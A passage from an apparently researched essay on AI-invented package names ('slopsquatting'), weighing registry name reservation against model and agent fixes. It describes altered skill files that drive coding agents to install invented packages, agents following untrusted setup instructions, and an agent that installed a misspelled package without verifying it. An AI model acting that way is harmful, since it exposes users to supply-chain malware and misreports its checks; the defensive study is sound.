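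PyPI has also lacked a list of names to block. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, one respondent had no way to generate a list of likely misspellings to block, so they invited a user to email one to the administrators. A study like Churilov's produces such a list for invented names.

### SquatGuard

In May 2026 two people acted on this argument without waiting for a registry. Their project, SquatGuard, publishes harmless packages under names they expect models to invent. One founder, who appears to go by phildini online, announced it in the Python forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good* and explains it more fully in the essay *Plastic Flowers to Protect the Hive*. The announcement describes the other founder only as a "security research friend".

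The names that caused concern consist of `mcp-` and a noun. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides such tools. Many real servers have names of this form, so an invented one looks normal. Agents also often start these servers from a settings file, without anyone typing the name again. UpGuard, a security company, examined 18,000 public settings files for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and found mistyped MCP server names in them. Those were human errors, but they show that wrong names end up in files that agents use.

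Attackers had already taken an interest in MCP. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* describes how someone copied the code of a genuine server, made for the email service Postmark, and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Semgrep also points out that a package from a new account would normally attract almost nobody, which is why attackers rely on names close to trusted ones. When a model invents a package name, its recommendations can lead users to whatever an attacker uploads under that name.

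SquatGuard occupied at least six names on PyPI. PyPI's *mcp-verify* (2026) and SquatGuard's *mcp-clean* carry the same notice. The description "SquatGuard MCP Template for Python" also appears in PyPI's *recent updates for mcp-tool-check* (2026) and in the matching records for *mcp-watcher*, *mcp-quarantine* and *mcp-pentest*. Five of the six had a release between 4 and 6 May. The project also holds at least one name on npm, where Pkg Stats' *mcp-clean* shows a package with the same "Template for Python" description. The founders gave no total in their announcement, but a critic in the thread accused them of taking most of the `mcp-` names, so the real number may be much higher.

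Each notice begins by describing the package as a defensive registration and warning readers that an AI hallucination may have sent them there. It then refers them to a list of security risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The founders reason that models invent names that sound right and attackers register them, so the fix is to "get there first". They call this the Flamme Protocol, by which they mean leaving protective knowledge where learners will look before an enemy leaves mines there.

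The packages are supposed to do more than occupy a name. According to the notice, each one acknowledges what it finds, does not carry out instructions hidden in it, sets suspicious content aside and tries to clean up the agent's environment. The installable files for `mcp-verify` and `mcp-clean` are only 3.5 kilobytes each, so any code that does this must be short. Both packages have a signed record of where the file came from. For `mcp-clean`, the record leads to SquatGuard's public code repository, so an outsider can check who is behind the package, which was not possible with the 1,525 empty projects of 2025.

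The founder who wrote the announcement wanted to act "before attackers catch wise"; the founders did not claim that an attack was under way. The same founder later argued that large companies are spending millions of dollars to persuade people with little technical skill to adopt habits that experienced programmers know to be dangerous. Some of these people are new to PyPI, and the founder wanted to protect them and, with luck, teach them something. The fifth step of the argument rests on this moral premise, which several people in the thread rejected.

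SquatGuard's founders did not want to keep the job, and their announcement ends with an offer to hand it over to an institution. One reply advised asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead, because its writer had once tried well-meant mass squatting and learned that it breaks PEP 541. Prohibiting the names would also mean that no one has to trust two volunteers, and the security of their accounts, for as long as they hold the names.

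### Broad and narrow reservation

One broad proposal is to reserve any name that a model invents. A narrower one is to reserve a name only if several models invent it independently or if it has already hosted malware. SquatGuard is closer to the broad proposal. In the announcement and on the package pages, its founders don't mention any model that had produced any of the six names, and they seem to have worked from a pattern that looked risky.

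The broad proposal sets no limit on how many names a registry would reserve, because every new question or new model can produce another. Most of these names will never appear again. Hardly anyone will ask for a name that one model produced once, so an attacker gains little from it and a registry gains little by blocking it. An honest publisher who wants that name still loses as much as if models produced it often. For example, `mcp-verify` would be a good name for a tool that verifies MCP servers.

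The narrow proposal blocks fewer names, and those are the ones an attacker would want most. Churilov's universal set has 88 names on PyPI and 16 on npm, and four of the npm names are already safe inside Ember's scope. An administrator could review such a list by hand in a day or two and remove any name that an honest project plainly deserves. That largely answers Jones's worry about workload, at least for the first list. A publisher who is refused a name can also check the reason, because anyone can put the questions to the models again. If new models stop producing the name, the registry has grounds to release it, much as Coghlan was prepared to release `pkg_resources`.

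Reserving names that once hosted malware is even easier to defend, because the registry does not have to predict whether they will be abused. OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists an npm package that used a name coding agents commonly run. When installed, the package sent the machine's name and the current folder to a server. The server's address contained the word "canary", a common label for harmless tests, so a researcher may have published the package. The registry has much the same reason to reserve the name either way, because deleting the package does not stop agents from requesting it, and whoever claims the name next will receive those requests.

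The narrow rule would still miss some dangerous names. A rule that requires several models would not have caught `react-codeshift`, and the name got so few requests a day that it would hardly have stood out on a "common 404" list. Aikido warns that if an attacker had registered the name before Eriksen did, the attack could have spread by itself. To catch such names, a registry would also have to search public code for commands that install nonexistent packages, as Eriksen did. That would make the list longer, but each added name would come with evidence that it already appears in somebody's files.

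## The case against: open registration and the risk of gatekeeping

Reserving a name means that honest developers can no longer freely register it. Opponents of reservation doubt that anyone can block invented names without hurting publishers more than attackers would have hurt users, though few deny that models invent names. They can point to PyPI, which had to withdraw a detector and was slow to release a batch of blocked names.

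### Good names for real projects

Models invent names much as developers choose real ones, so a name that several models invent is likely to be short, descriptive and easy to guess. Honest publishers want names like that too. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, the person who handles malware reports pointed out that Python projects share a limited set of possible names.

Software has trouble telling invented package names from genuine ones. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether the packages a coding model recommends are genuine. The classifier flagged 179 recommendations as invented, but about half of them existed on PyPI. The study treats these as squatted names or poor lookalikes, although one is `taskgraph`, which it attributes to Mozilla.

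Churilov checked the registries again in November 2026, about six months after the five models had produced 2,282 invented names, and found that people had registered 25 of them. One package had carried malware, two were empty, and the other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. If most of those 22 are honest projects, a registry that had blocked every invented name would have turned away about twenty publishers to stop one known attack.

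That counts against the broad proposal, but the narrow one does better. Of the 104 names in the universal set, only one was registered, and the package uploaded under it was empty. On this evidence, blocking the whole set would not have affected any honest publishers in those six months. But the result probably makes the narrow proposal look better than it is, because PyPI's existing rules already blocked many of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that only 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list were open to registration. A publisher who tried to register one of the others would have got an error and not been counted. Even so, the set's 88 Python names are few compared with the more than 130,000 new projects that people created on PyPI in 2025, according to PyPI (2025).

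There seems to be no documented case of a publisher losing a name because a model had invented it, but in several cases PyPI has refused a sensible name for other reasons. Forró (2022) had written a Python library for editing spec files, which contain the build instructions for Linux packages, and wanted to call it `specfile`, but PyPI rejected the name. After 18 days without an answer to a support request, Forró was considering `python-specfile` instead.

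The publisher in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI* eventually worked out a likely reason for the refusal. Somebody had once used the name for a project related to Dropbox, and the administrators had apparently deleted the project and prohibited the name. When a registry reserves a name that once hosted malware, it also turns away later publishers who had no part in the abuse and may not even know about it. Such reservations otherwise look like the easiest kind to defend.

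### Who decides, and who can fool them

SquatGuard, the volunteer project that occupies names beginning with `mcp-`, drew criticism in the Python forum. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, one critic told its founders that they had made themselves gatekeepers, because any legitimate project that wanted one of the names would now have to ask them or whoever they chose to trust. The critic added that the danger remained, since a dishonest claimant could talk them into handing over a name, and that the attacks the project was meant to prevent had not happened yet. Another objection was that names outside the `mcp-` group carry the same risks.

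In the reply with the most approval, a commenter advised the founders to have PyPI's administrators prohibit the names, arguing that the founders were breaking PEP 541 and making extra work for themselves. The founder who answered the critics talked about protecting newcomers but did not address the objection about gatekeeping. However, the founders had already invited an institution to take over in their announcement, which concedes much of the objection.

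Some people with a stake in particular names have disliked a rule that ignores good motives. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, the owner of several placeholders for Microsoft's trademarks favoured allowing them because they help explain why a name is unavailable. Microsoft had needed lawyers to obtain a couple of those names. But a trademark owner holds a few names that people associate with one company, and SquatGuard's founders had no such claim to `mcp-` followed by an ordinary noun.

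If PyPI prohibits the names instead, someone must still decide who may claim them. An administrator admitted in the same discussion that PyPI had no way to tell who maintained an outside project. Claims to invented names are easier to judge in one respect, because the names have no rightful owner for an attacker to impersonate. Claimants would only have to show that their project is genuine.

A patient attacker can publish harmless code first and add the malicious code later. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names in *ConfuGuard* and found that in 32 of them, or 13.3 percent, the harmful code arrived at least five days after the first release. A reviewer who looked at such a package on its first day would have seen nothing wrong. Reviewing a project before giving it a reserved name therefore stops careless attackers better than careful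 ones, but it leaves users no worse off than they are now, when an attacker can take a free name without review. The gatekeeping objection therefore seems strong against private holders of names, and weaker against a registry that prohibits a short list of names and releases them after reviewing the project.

### The detector that PyPI withdrew

Reviewing names by hand is slow, so people have repeatedly asked PyPI to automate it. In *Detect packages being published with typo'ish names*, aaronlelevier (2018) proposed an algorithm that would block new packages with names very similar to those of well-known ones, at least until a person had looked at them. The request followed news of twelve malicious Python packages, several with names similar to the web framework Django's. A contributor who discussed the idea with two of PyPI's maintainers in 2019 reported that it would be hard to do without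 "LOTS of false positives". The plan was to start by only flagging suspicious packages and add automatic refusals later.

PyPI added a monitor for likely typosquats in code change 5001 and removed it in change 8807. An administrator explained in May 2021 that the monitor had been "far too noisy" even as an aid to people investigating possible squats, so automatic blocking was not an option.

Part of the trouble was that developers like short names. The usual measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. Two changes turn `flask` into `black`, a well-known code formatter, but nobody would confuse them. Among long names, a distance of two usually means a misspelling.

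The administrator was responding to a blunter rule, which jspeed-meyers (2021) proposed in *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages*. PyPI would refuse every new name within two edits of any of its 1,000 most downloaded packages, so nobody would have to decide whether a package was malicious. Of 40 past attacks on PyPI that jspeed-meyers had studied with a colleague, 18 used names within two edits of the target, so the rule would have missed more than half of them while refusing many legitimate names. Another participant suggested basing the distance on the name's length by dividing the number of letters by five, rounding up, and capping the result at three. Under that formula, `flask` and `black` would no longer conflict. jspeed-meyers also offered to exempt names shorter than five letters, since only one of the 40 attacks had imitated such a name. The discussion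 ended without a decision.

In 2025 PyPI introduced automatic typosquatting detection for new projects. It compares each new name with likely misspellings of about 200 projects that other packages depend on, a much narrower test than the one from 2021.

PyPI's older filter for similar names has also produced odd refusals. In *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of `nomad-tools` reported that it stopped them from publishing `nomadtools`, even though the new name resembled only their own project. *Typo squatting on PyPI* describes someone who was refused `mcp-shield` but could begin registering a name that swaps two letters of the real package `automat`.

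False alarms of this kind are common in tests that look only at names. Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled packages that an earlier detector had flagged by name but that contained no known malware. Of the 601 they could still inspect, 464 (77 percent) were benign. They reduced the false-positive rate to 13 percent by also considering each package's description, maintainers and version history. A registry can use that information to decide which packages to investigate, but none of it exists for a name that nobody has registered.

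*Typosquatting in package managers* (2025), a post on Nesbitt's website, calls false positives "politically difficult" because a registry annoys legitimate authors when it refuses a name for being one letter short of a popular one.

Defenders of reservation can reply that they want PyPI to block particular names that researchers have seen models produce, from a list short enough to review by hand, rather than apply a similarity rule. This is a good answer, but such lists also contain mistakes. Churilov's universal set once had 127 names and now has 104, and 26 of the Python names that Churilov dropped came from correct code in which the module's name differs from the package's. Blocking those names might have done little harm, since people do try to install packages by their module names, but the reason for blocking them would have been wrong, and a publisher would have been right to appeal.

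### The Fedora names

The best-documented test of blocking a long list of names in advance involved Fedora, a Linux distribution that repackages Python projects. In 2020 its packagers wanted their names to match PyPI's, so that `pip install` followed by a Fedora project's name would fetch the same software, fetch nothing, or fail with a reasonable message. More than 250 of Fedora's Python packages were missing from PyPI, and PyPI's administrators temporarily blocked those names while the two communities talked. Viktorin acknowledged in *Draft of New Python Packaging Guidelines* that this kept out "potential trolls, but also legitimate owners".

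Viktorin wanted a better option than blocking names. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, he proposed amending PEP 541 so that anyone could hold a name with an empty package if the name was a misspelling of a popular project, belonged to software distributed outside PyPI, or was a trademark. The package's description would have to give the reason. Administrators would need to step in only when somebody disputed a reservation.

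In a second draft, Viktorin proposed three new classifiers for reserved names, "External", "Legal" and "Typo". Classifiers are standard tags that publishers can add to their PyPI projects, so people could search for reservations, and PyPI could convert them all at once if it ever built a proper system. Packages tagged "Typo" would get less protection than the others, because administrators could delete them without warning and prohibit the name instead.

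An administrator thought the labels were unnecessary for something so rare, and said it was easier to block a whole list of names than to handle disputes over them. Viktorin agreed that blocking was easy but asked "what about unblocking", since the maintainers of 250 projects would be ready to publish at different times. The third draft left out the labels, but the administrators still preferred blocking. Viktorin then withdrew the amendment to PEP 541, and the names remained on PyPI's list.

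By then the maintainer of `libiio`, one of the projects for which PyPI was holding a name, had already heard that the name was taken and published under a different one. Viktorin found out a few weeks too late. The administrators agreed to copy Viktorin in on similar requests, but later posts in *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry* show that delays continued. A request for `rpl` had been pending since October, and another took three months because an administrator had missed a notification. Philippsen, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, could not release a tool called `rpmautospec` on PyPI and believed that PyPI had blocked the name to prevent squatting. After about three weeks, Philippsen had heard nothing.

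Everyone involved was acting in good faith, and the Fedora names had advantages that invented names lack. Each belonged to an existing project, and Viktorin was there to remind PyPI about it. Nobody would do that for a name that only models had used. However, PyPI now answers faster. According to PyPI (2026), requests about names were 16 months behind when its first support specialist started in July 2024. By December 2025 the backlog was gone, and the average wait was about a week for a first response, though not necessarily for a decision.

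### Does protection make people careless?

One critic in the SquatGuard thread thought the project would enable newcomers' bad habits. In this critic's view, the responsible way to welcome new users is to tell them not to run untrusted code from the internet or assume that PyPI is safe.

Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel better protected take more risks. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) describes one version, the "risk thermostat", in which people balance their appetite for risk against the danger they perceive. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in package installation. The same work mentions a study in which only half of adults said they would change their online behaviour after becoming victims of cybercrime. If real harm changes habits that little, a registry's blocklist may not change them much either.

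The closest thing to evidence comes from Ruby. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered the package name `bundle`, which people type when they mean `bundler`. The package installs `bundler` and has 8 million downloads. *typosquatting in package managers* calls this sort of squatting a public service. A sceptic could answer that people have no reason to correct the wrong command because it works. The download count can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many people would have made the mistake anyway.

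*typosquatting nltk on pypi* describes a placeholder that avoids this problem. Its name was a misspelling of `nltk`, a language-processing library, and its installation stopped with a message giving the correct command, so the user still had to fix the mistake.

A prohibited name also avoids this problem, since the user gets the same "not found" error as before. The objection therefore applies mainly to placeholders that install successfully. People may still hear about the policy and assume that PyPI has blocked every dangerous name. They would be badly mistaken, because the universal set makes up less than 5 percent of the names in Churilov's test.

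### Conditions for a fair block

Defenders of reservation can answer many of these objections by limiting how a registry blocks names. The most familiar limit is release on request, which PyPI already practises. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a developer had persuaded the owner of `depl` to delete an unused project, but the similarity filter refused the name because of a project called `depi`. An administrator released the name ahead of the queue because there was no previous owner to track down. Most invented names would have no previous owner either. In the Fedora discussion, an administrator also suggested letting PyPI's moderators release names, so that requests would not have to wait for the few people with full access.

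An expiry date on reservations would help publishers who never ask for a reserved name. Viktorin hoped that PyPI would eventually unblock all the Fedora names, but there was no deadline for doing so. With invented names, however, an attacker can wait for a fixed expiry date. Before releasing a name, the registry would have to put the same questions to current models again and search public code for remaining uses of the name.

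Published criteria would let a refused publisher check whether the registry had followed its own rules. The registry could publish them without the list of reserved names, which could show attackers what to try on other registries. That risk may be smaller than it seems. Churilov's list was accidentally public for six months, and people registered its names no more often than unpublished ones, although the study could have detected only a large increase. As a compromise, the registry could offer a lookup page where a developer enters one name and learns whether it is available.

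Criteria should also protect people who already hold a name. Lev's proposal for reserved prefixes does this by blocking new registrations and leaving existing projects alone.

Appeals are routine enough that PyPI's support tracker has separate labels for prohibited names and for names that the similarity filter refused, but PyPI has no deadline for answering them. If it had to release a name whenever it failed to answer within two weeks, Forró and Philippsen would both have received their names in time, but an attacker could also get a name by applying during a busy month.

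## The case for fixing models and agents instead

Lists, reviews and appeals would take up registry staff's time, and the mistakes behind them come from other companies' products. A rival view therefore holds that responsibility lies with the companies whose models invent the names and the developers whose agents act on them. A registry can also block only the names it has predicted, while a model that stops inventing names or an agent that checks each one needs no such list.

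### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Law and economics has a standard test for disputes like this. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. If a manufacturer can put a guard on a saw for five dollars, while every buyer would need hours of extra care to be equally safe, the manufacturer should be responsible for preventing accidents, whether or not it did anything wrong.

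Under the test, whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost has the duty to do so, regardless of who is to blame. The case for fixing models and agents instead therefore requires evidence that model makers or agent developers can prevent the harm more cheaply than registries can. The popular argument that it seems unfair to make registries clean up names they did not invent is insufficient because it concerns only blame.

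Users are the weakest candidates, because there are millions of them and each would have to check every name. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) gives an example of how long a wrong name can stay in use. Python programmers who want the machine-learning library `scikit-learn` often try to install `sklearn`, the name they see in code. The `sklearn` package is an outdated stub with a message to install `scikit-learn` instead, yet in June 2026 it still had about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days. Automated systems probably made many of these requests, but in that case someone put the wrong name into those systems and never corrected it.

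There are few model makers, but a fix in a new model does not reach old models or text already written. Agent developers are also few, and their software can check a name just before the install, whichever model wrote it and even if it came from a skill file. That check does not protect someone who copies a command out of a chat window. A registry can protect users in all these cases, but only from names on its list, and some of the burden falls on honest publishers.

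### Training the names out of a model

Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a way to retrain a finished model so that it writes fewer invented names. They call it Adaptive Unlearning, and it repeats four steps:

1. Give the model coding tasks that tend to produce invented names, and collect its answers.
2. Look up every package name in those answers in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
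3. Adjust the model so that the real names become likelier and the invented ones less likely, while the rest of its output stays about the same.
4. When a task stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, have the model reword it and start again. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid the mistake only for one wording.

The third step minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

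The first and last are the usual penalty in language-model training, which falls as the model gives a piece of text a higher probability. The middle one works the other way:

$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to an invented name $y$, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Once $p(y)$ is far below $p_0(y)$, the penalty is close to zero and training stops lowering $p(y)$. Older methods keep lowering it, which can damage the model's other abilities.

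The method cut the share of invented names by 88 percent in one DeepSeek coding model and by 78 percent in a larger one, which also lost about four points on coding tests. These are large reductions, but Spracklen and colleagues trained the models on 20 tasks chosen because they produced many invented names, then tested them on 40 rewordings of the same tasks. The results show that the training still works when a task is reworded, but not that it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to invent names. The researchers did not have the computing budget to try the method on the largest commercial models.

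The method also depends on a copy of PyPI's list that contains no names invented by models. If someone has already registered such a name, as an attack or a harmless placeholder, the training will reinforce the model's use of it.

### Controlling the name as the model writes it

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software can restrict which token comes next. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this only after the model has started to write an install command. Its software then blocks every token that could not lead to a name on the registry's list, and lets the name end only where a listed name ends. If the model had written `@opentelemetry/auto`, for example, such software would allow the hyphen that continues to the real package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, but not a space.

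When software limited the five open models tested to real package names in install commands, they wrote no invented ones, which is almost true by definition. The models took 7 to 28 percent longer to answer and did just as well on a coding test. A real package may still be the wrong one, because a model that can't finish the name it was writing may end up with an unrelated package that starts the same way.

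The age of the list matters too. An old list leaves out new honest projects, but updating it adds whatever attackers have registered since. Liu and colleagues tested only chat answers with commands for pip, Python's package manager, and not agents or the files in which projects list their dependencies.

A milder approach, called retrieval, looks up real packages and shows them to the model before it answers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight small open models. Retrieval had the best average result, but its effect depended heavily on the programming language. It lowered the rate of invented names by 10.7 percentage points in Python and by more than 20 points in Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript it raised the rate by 12.7 points, possibly because the search of npm returned poor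 matches.

Asking the models to review their own answers lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. Djire and colleagues got the same average by making the models always choose the most likely token. When the prompt asked for a package that doesn't exist, all the models did much worse with most languages, and defences that only changed how the models chose tokens were unreliable. Retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate in 29 of 32 combinations of model and language.

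The figures below come from different tests, so only the change within a row means much. The fine-tuned model in the first row is from an earlier study, and Liu and colleagues ran it again for comparison.

| Remedy | Tested by | Model | Invented names | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 16.1% to 2.7% | 72.6 to 45.7 |
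| Adaptive Unlearning | Spracklen and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 21.2% to 2.6% | 67.0 to 68.6 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | Spracklen and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 27.8% to 6.1% | 77.4 to 73.2 |
| Only listed names allowed | Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 16.1% to 0% | 72.6 to 72.6 |
| Retrieval | Djire and colleagues | Average of eight small models | 29.7% to 18.1% | Not measured |

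Ordinary fine-tuning was a poor trade-off, since the model lost more than a third of its coding score. The newer methods did much less damage. This evidence suggests that a model maker could probably remove most invented names with only a modest loss in coding performance, although all of these models are small and the largest ones may behave differently.

### Agents that look names up

An agent can search the web or check the registry before it installs a package. Park took the ten tasks on which models without tools had invented the most names and ran them by hand in three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as those models. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented even fewer, but still some. Sometimes it found a JavaScript package in the search results and used its name in a Python project.

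Newer agents often, but not always, consult the registry without being told to. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents coding tasks and recorded how they added packages. For Java projects, Claude Opus 5.5 checked Maven Central before listing dependencies in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30.

Bagmar and Saraf found no fixed check in any of the four agent programs they tested: Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. All four relied on the model, or on a person reading the command. The same model could catch an attack in one program and install the package in another. Agents almost always corrected obvious misspellings but were less reliable when the wrong name was a plausible variant of the real one.

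In one case, an agent installed a misspelled package. When the researchers asked whether it had verified the name, it listed the checks it had skipped. A security reminder in the prompt helped only with the danger it mentioned. A small program that checked the name, source and version before any code ran fixed most of the problem.

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, works this way. It uses a hook, a program that the agent software runs automatically at a fixed point. When the agent is about to save a list of dependencies, YUL looks up each one. If a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and prompts the agent to choose a real one. The published results are for outdated versions, which the agents corrected in more than 90 percent of cases, rather than for invented names. YUL also allows install commands that don't specify a version, which is how people and agents write many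 of them.

An existence check, like the "not found" error, catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it. The check adds little right before an install, which would fail anyway, but it helps when an agent writes a name into a file that someone will use later, as happened with `react-codeshift`. Park warns that once an attacker has registered the name, a successful check can give users a false sense of security. A placeholder package has the same effect.

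### Judging packages that already exist

Once someone has registered a hallucinated name, a detector has to assess the package itself. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that looks for packages that appeared on PyPI within the last 180 days and have only one release, no named author or hardly any description. It gives each warning a probability, and a company can then block the package or send it to a person for review. A recent package without a named author gets 30 percent, a figure based on engineers' judgement rather than data.

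Hillah and colleagues tried the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. It flagged ten that an existence check would have passed, and all ten traced back to two packages. The researchers say both packages may be legitimate young projects. The test shows that software can detect new packages with little information about them, but not that it can tell which ones are attacks.

The classifier in *Names Can Hurt* has a similar problem. The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provided 82 percent of the information it used, and a one-line rule based on those two facts worked equally well. *Names Can Hurt* acknowledges that the classifier would keep flagging new legitimate packages for months. An attacker could add a GitHub link in a minute, though the study did not test this.

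A detector that wrongly flags a package harms the publisher less than a registry that wrongly blocks a name. The publisher loses some installs until the package is older or someone has reviewed it, but doesn't have to choose another name.

### Settings in package managers

A company can limit installs to approved packages by running a private registry that holds only packages someone has reviewed. Both pip and npm can install from such a registry instead of the public one. An invented name then fails even if an attacker has registered it on PyPI. Reviewing packages takes staff time, and the arrangement is of little use to a beginner working alone. The company also has to stop agents from installing from other registries. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time a project's setup instructions told them to.

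Setting a minimum age for releases takes less work. The package manager ignores any release younger than, say, seven days, in the hope that somebody will find the harmful ones first. The JavaScript package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun have a setting for this, and Python's uv and pip can ignore everything uploaded after a chosen date. If an attacker registers an invented name today, a user with such a setting who tries to install the package gets an error, much as if the name were still unregistered.

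This protection works better for popular packages than for invented names. When an attacker takes over a popular package, thousands of people install the new version and someone soon notices. Few people install a package with an invented name, so a malicious one can go unnoticed for longer. The 2017 attacks on PyPI and npm both lasted longer than a week, so a seven-day limit would have protected only people who requested the packages in the first week. A limit of a month or more would catch more attacks, but it would also delay security fixes unless users could make exceptions.

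Sharma and colleagues object to minimum ages because every day of delay leaves a project on an older version with known faults. Their tool, YUL, requires the latest release, so an agent that used it with a minimum age could get stuck whenever that release was too new to install. A sensible compromise would be a long minimum age for packages that are new to a project and a short one for updates to packages it already uses.

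Some package managers can also ask the user before downloading a package. npm's `npx` tool normally does this when it doesn't already have the package, but an agent can turn the prompt off by adding a flag.

By Calabresi's test, agent developers seem to be the best candidates to take responsibility for the installs that agents run. They could make agents refuse very new packages by default and ask a person about obscure ones. This would take little effort and would work for any invented name. It would not help people who copy commands by hand. To protect them, prohibiting a name at the registry probably takes less effort than anything a model maker could do about models it has already released.

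### What model makers have said and shipped

The same company often makes both the model and the agent, so it could apply remedies to both. These companies' public claims tend to be about factual errors in general. Spracklen and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of GPT-5, in which the company reported improvements of 45 to 80 percent on tests of factual accuracy, and note that Anthropic and Google also discussed factual errors when they released Claude 4 and Gemini 3. A model can improve on these tests and still get package names wrong. The five models in Churilov's test came out after GPT-5, and all of them invented names.

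The safeguards that companies have shipped for agents mostly leave users to decide which commands to run. Claude Code shows a preview of each command and waits for approval. It also supports hooks, so outsiders could build YUL for it. Codex CLI and Copilot CLI run commands without asking if the user starts them with certain flags. A company that offers hooks has already done most of the engineering for a package check. It could ship a check that is on by default, which would protect users who have never heard of hooks.

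### Shared errors, old models and borrowed instructions

No single company can solve the problem for everyone, because models from different companies invent many of the same names. If four companies removed a name and a fifth did not, an attacker could still use it to reach the fifth company's users. Each fix would make the name less useful to attackers, though, and companies could share lists of names to remove.

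Shared errors also make it risky to have one model check another. In *Names Can Hurt*, a small Llama model failed to answer 85 tasks without using suspicious names and passed them to a larger model from the same family. The larger one failed on 71, often with the same names. *Names Can Hurt* recommends using a second model from another maker but does not test this. Doing so might help with many names, though not with the 104 that all five of Churilov's models invented.

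Liu and colleagues tested their method on open models of the kind people run on their own machines. The developers of programs that run these models could build the method in, although users would still have to update the programs. This weakens one possible argument for reservation, that nobody will ever correct local models.

Model makers also have no control over the instructions that users add later. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a skill file can make a model invent far more names even when nothing in the file looks malicious. With an ordinary skill file, an open coding model from Alibaba gave at least one invented name in about 4 percent of its answers. With the altered files, the share rose to 58 percent on one set of questions and 79 percent on another. Agents in three programs went on to run the install in 60 to 91 percent of tests with altered files,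 compared with less than 3.5 percent with an ordinary file. Existing scanners for malicious skills did not catch the problem.

The altered files also changed which names the model invented, so a registry that had reserved only the names it invents when answering ordinary questions would miss many of the new ones. An agent that refused every package less than a month old would not need to know the names in advance, but an attacker could get past it by waiting a month.

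## How many package names recur, and how many attackers take

Blocking invented names takes little effort only if a short list covers many of the names that models invent and stays useful when new models replace old ones. Attackers must also want the names on the list for blocking to be worthwhile. Two large studies have counted how often invented package names recur. Researchers know much less about the attackers, and some of the best figures on them exist because a confidential list became public by mistake.

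### The baseline from 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models about 19,200 programming tasks per language. Fourteen models did the tasks in both Python and JavaScript, and two only in Python. Half the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. In total, the 16 models produced 576,000 pieces of code.

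Import lines don't reliably reveal package names, and only about 7 percent of the answers contained an install command. The researchers therefore also asked each model which packages to install, as a stuck programmer might. They then looked up every name in lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7 percent) did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2 percent for OpenAI's three commercial models and 21.7 percent for the open ones. There were 205,474 different invented names, each appearing only about twice on average, so keeping a list of reserved names short looks difficult.

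Some names were much more persistent than that. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The name came back every time for 43 percent of the prompts and never came back for 39 percent. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by repeating prompts. But the reruns used the same wording, and real users phrase their questions differently, so 43 percent is probably close to an upper limit.

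Different models rarely invented the same name. In the Python tests, 81 percent of the invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. That is surprising, because the 16 included three GPT models and several versions each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek, which presumably shared much of their training data. If each new version of a model invents different names from its predecessor, a registry would have to update its list with every release.

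Rules against similar names would not have helped much either. Spracklen and colleagues found that nearly half of the invented Python names were at least six single-character changes away from any real package, and only 13 percent were within two. They also found that 8.7 percent of the invented names belonged to real npm packages, so the models had apparently confused Python with JavaScript. A developer who translates one of those packages into Python would want to keep its name, and blocking the name would make that harder.

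### The same questions in 2026

Between 22 and 28 April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models. Each model answered about 40,000 questions once, without tools, for a total of 199,840 answers. The first three columns of figures below show the share of each model's package names that it invented. The last column shows the share of its answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers affected |
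|---|---|---|---|---|
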